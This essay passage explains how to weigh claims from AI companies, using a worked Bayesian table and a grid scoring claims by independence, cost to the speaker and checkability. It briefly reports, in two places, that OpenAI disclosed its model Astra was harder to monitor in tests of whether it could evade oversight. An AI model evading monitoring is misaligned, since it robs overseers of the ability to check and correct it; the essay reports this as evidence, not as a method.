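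Delays can make commercial sense too, because another attack could drive away OpenAI's customers and lead to lawsuits. Astra's limited first release also gave the company time to add computing capacity. Still, postponing a training run loses OpenAI time in a race it badly wants to win, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech.

Developers also publish findings that make their products look worse. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. That disclosure could still serve as promotion, since a model that is hard to control also sounds powerful. But Anthropic admitted that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, which made its models sound less powerful.

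The amounts that companies spend also suggest that they believe their claims. OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and in October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But a company can spend this much without being confident that it will build AGI. If AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the company that built it, spending $250 billion would break even at a 2.5% chance of success. Ordinary sales of AI services could cover part of the cost even if AGI never arrived, and investors, who supply much of the money, share the losses.

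### How much to discount a claim

A company with a commercial interest in a claim can still be right. In June 2025 Apple was well behind its competitors in language models, so it had a reason to publish a paper that made reasoning models look weak. Critics discovered that some of the paper's puzzles were impossible by checking the puzzles, not by examining Apple's motives. The models had also failed on puzzles that could be solved, and this criticism did not explain those failures.

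A motive does affect how much to learn from someone's word. What matters is how much more likely the person would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. The table uses invented figures and starts from a 20% belief that a company's system has some important new ability:

| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
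| The company announces the ability | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The company passes a test it designed and published | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| An outside group finds the ability in its own test | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The announcement hardly changes the estimate, because the company would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Treating every claim from a company that benefits from it as evidence of the opposite is as much a mistake as believing it.

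Nobody knows these percentages, but three things help to estimate them. The first is whether the source is independent, meaning whether it gains from being believed and whether it has its own evidence. Ten articles about one press briefing count as a single source. The second is what the speaker could lose by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares, but his willingness to lose them is good evidence that he believed his warnings. It is much weaker evidence that the dates he predicted are right. The third is whether others can test the claim, which matters most because they then don't have to rely on anyone's honesty.

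| Claim | Independence | Cost to the speaker | Checkability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: this is the AGI era | None | Low since April 2026 | None without a definition | Very little |
| Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Fairly high; ARC Prize ran the test but accepts donations from AI companies | ARC Prize's reputation if wrong | Partial, since the games are secret | Considerable |
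| Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% | None | Low | Very limited | Little |
| Astra is harder to monitor | None | High | Partial | Considerable |
| LeCun: scaling language models won't be enough | Low; he runs a rival | Higher at Meta than now | No deadline or measure | Little as testimony |
| Marcus: no AI will do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Low; his reputation depends on doubt | Public embarrassment if wrong | High | Considerable once the date had passed |

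These weights apply only when we take someone's word. LeCun's opinion deserves little weight as testimony, but his argument that text prediction doesn't produce a world model led to questions that researchers could test on Othello boards and taxi routes. His need to fund a company doesn't change what the results of those tests mean.
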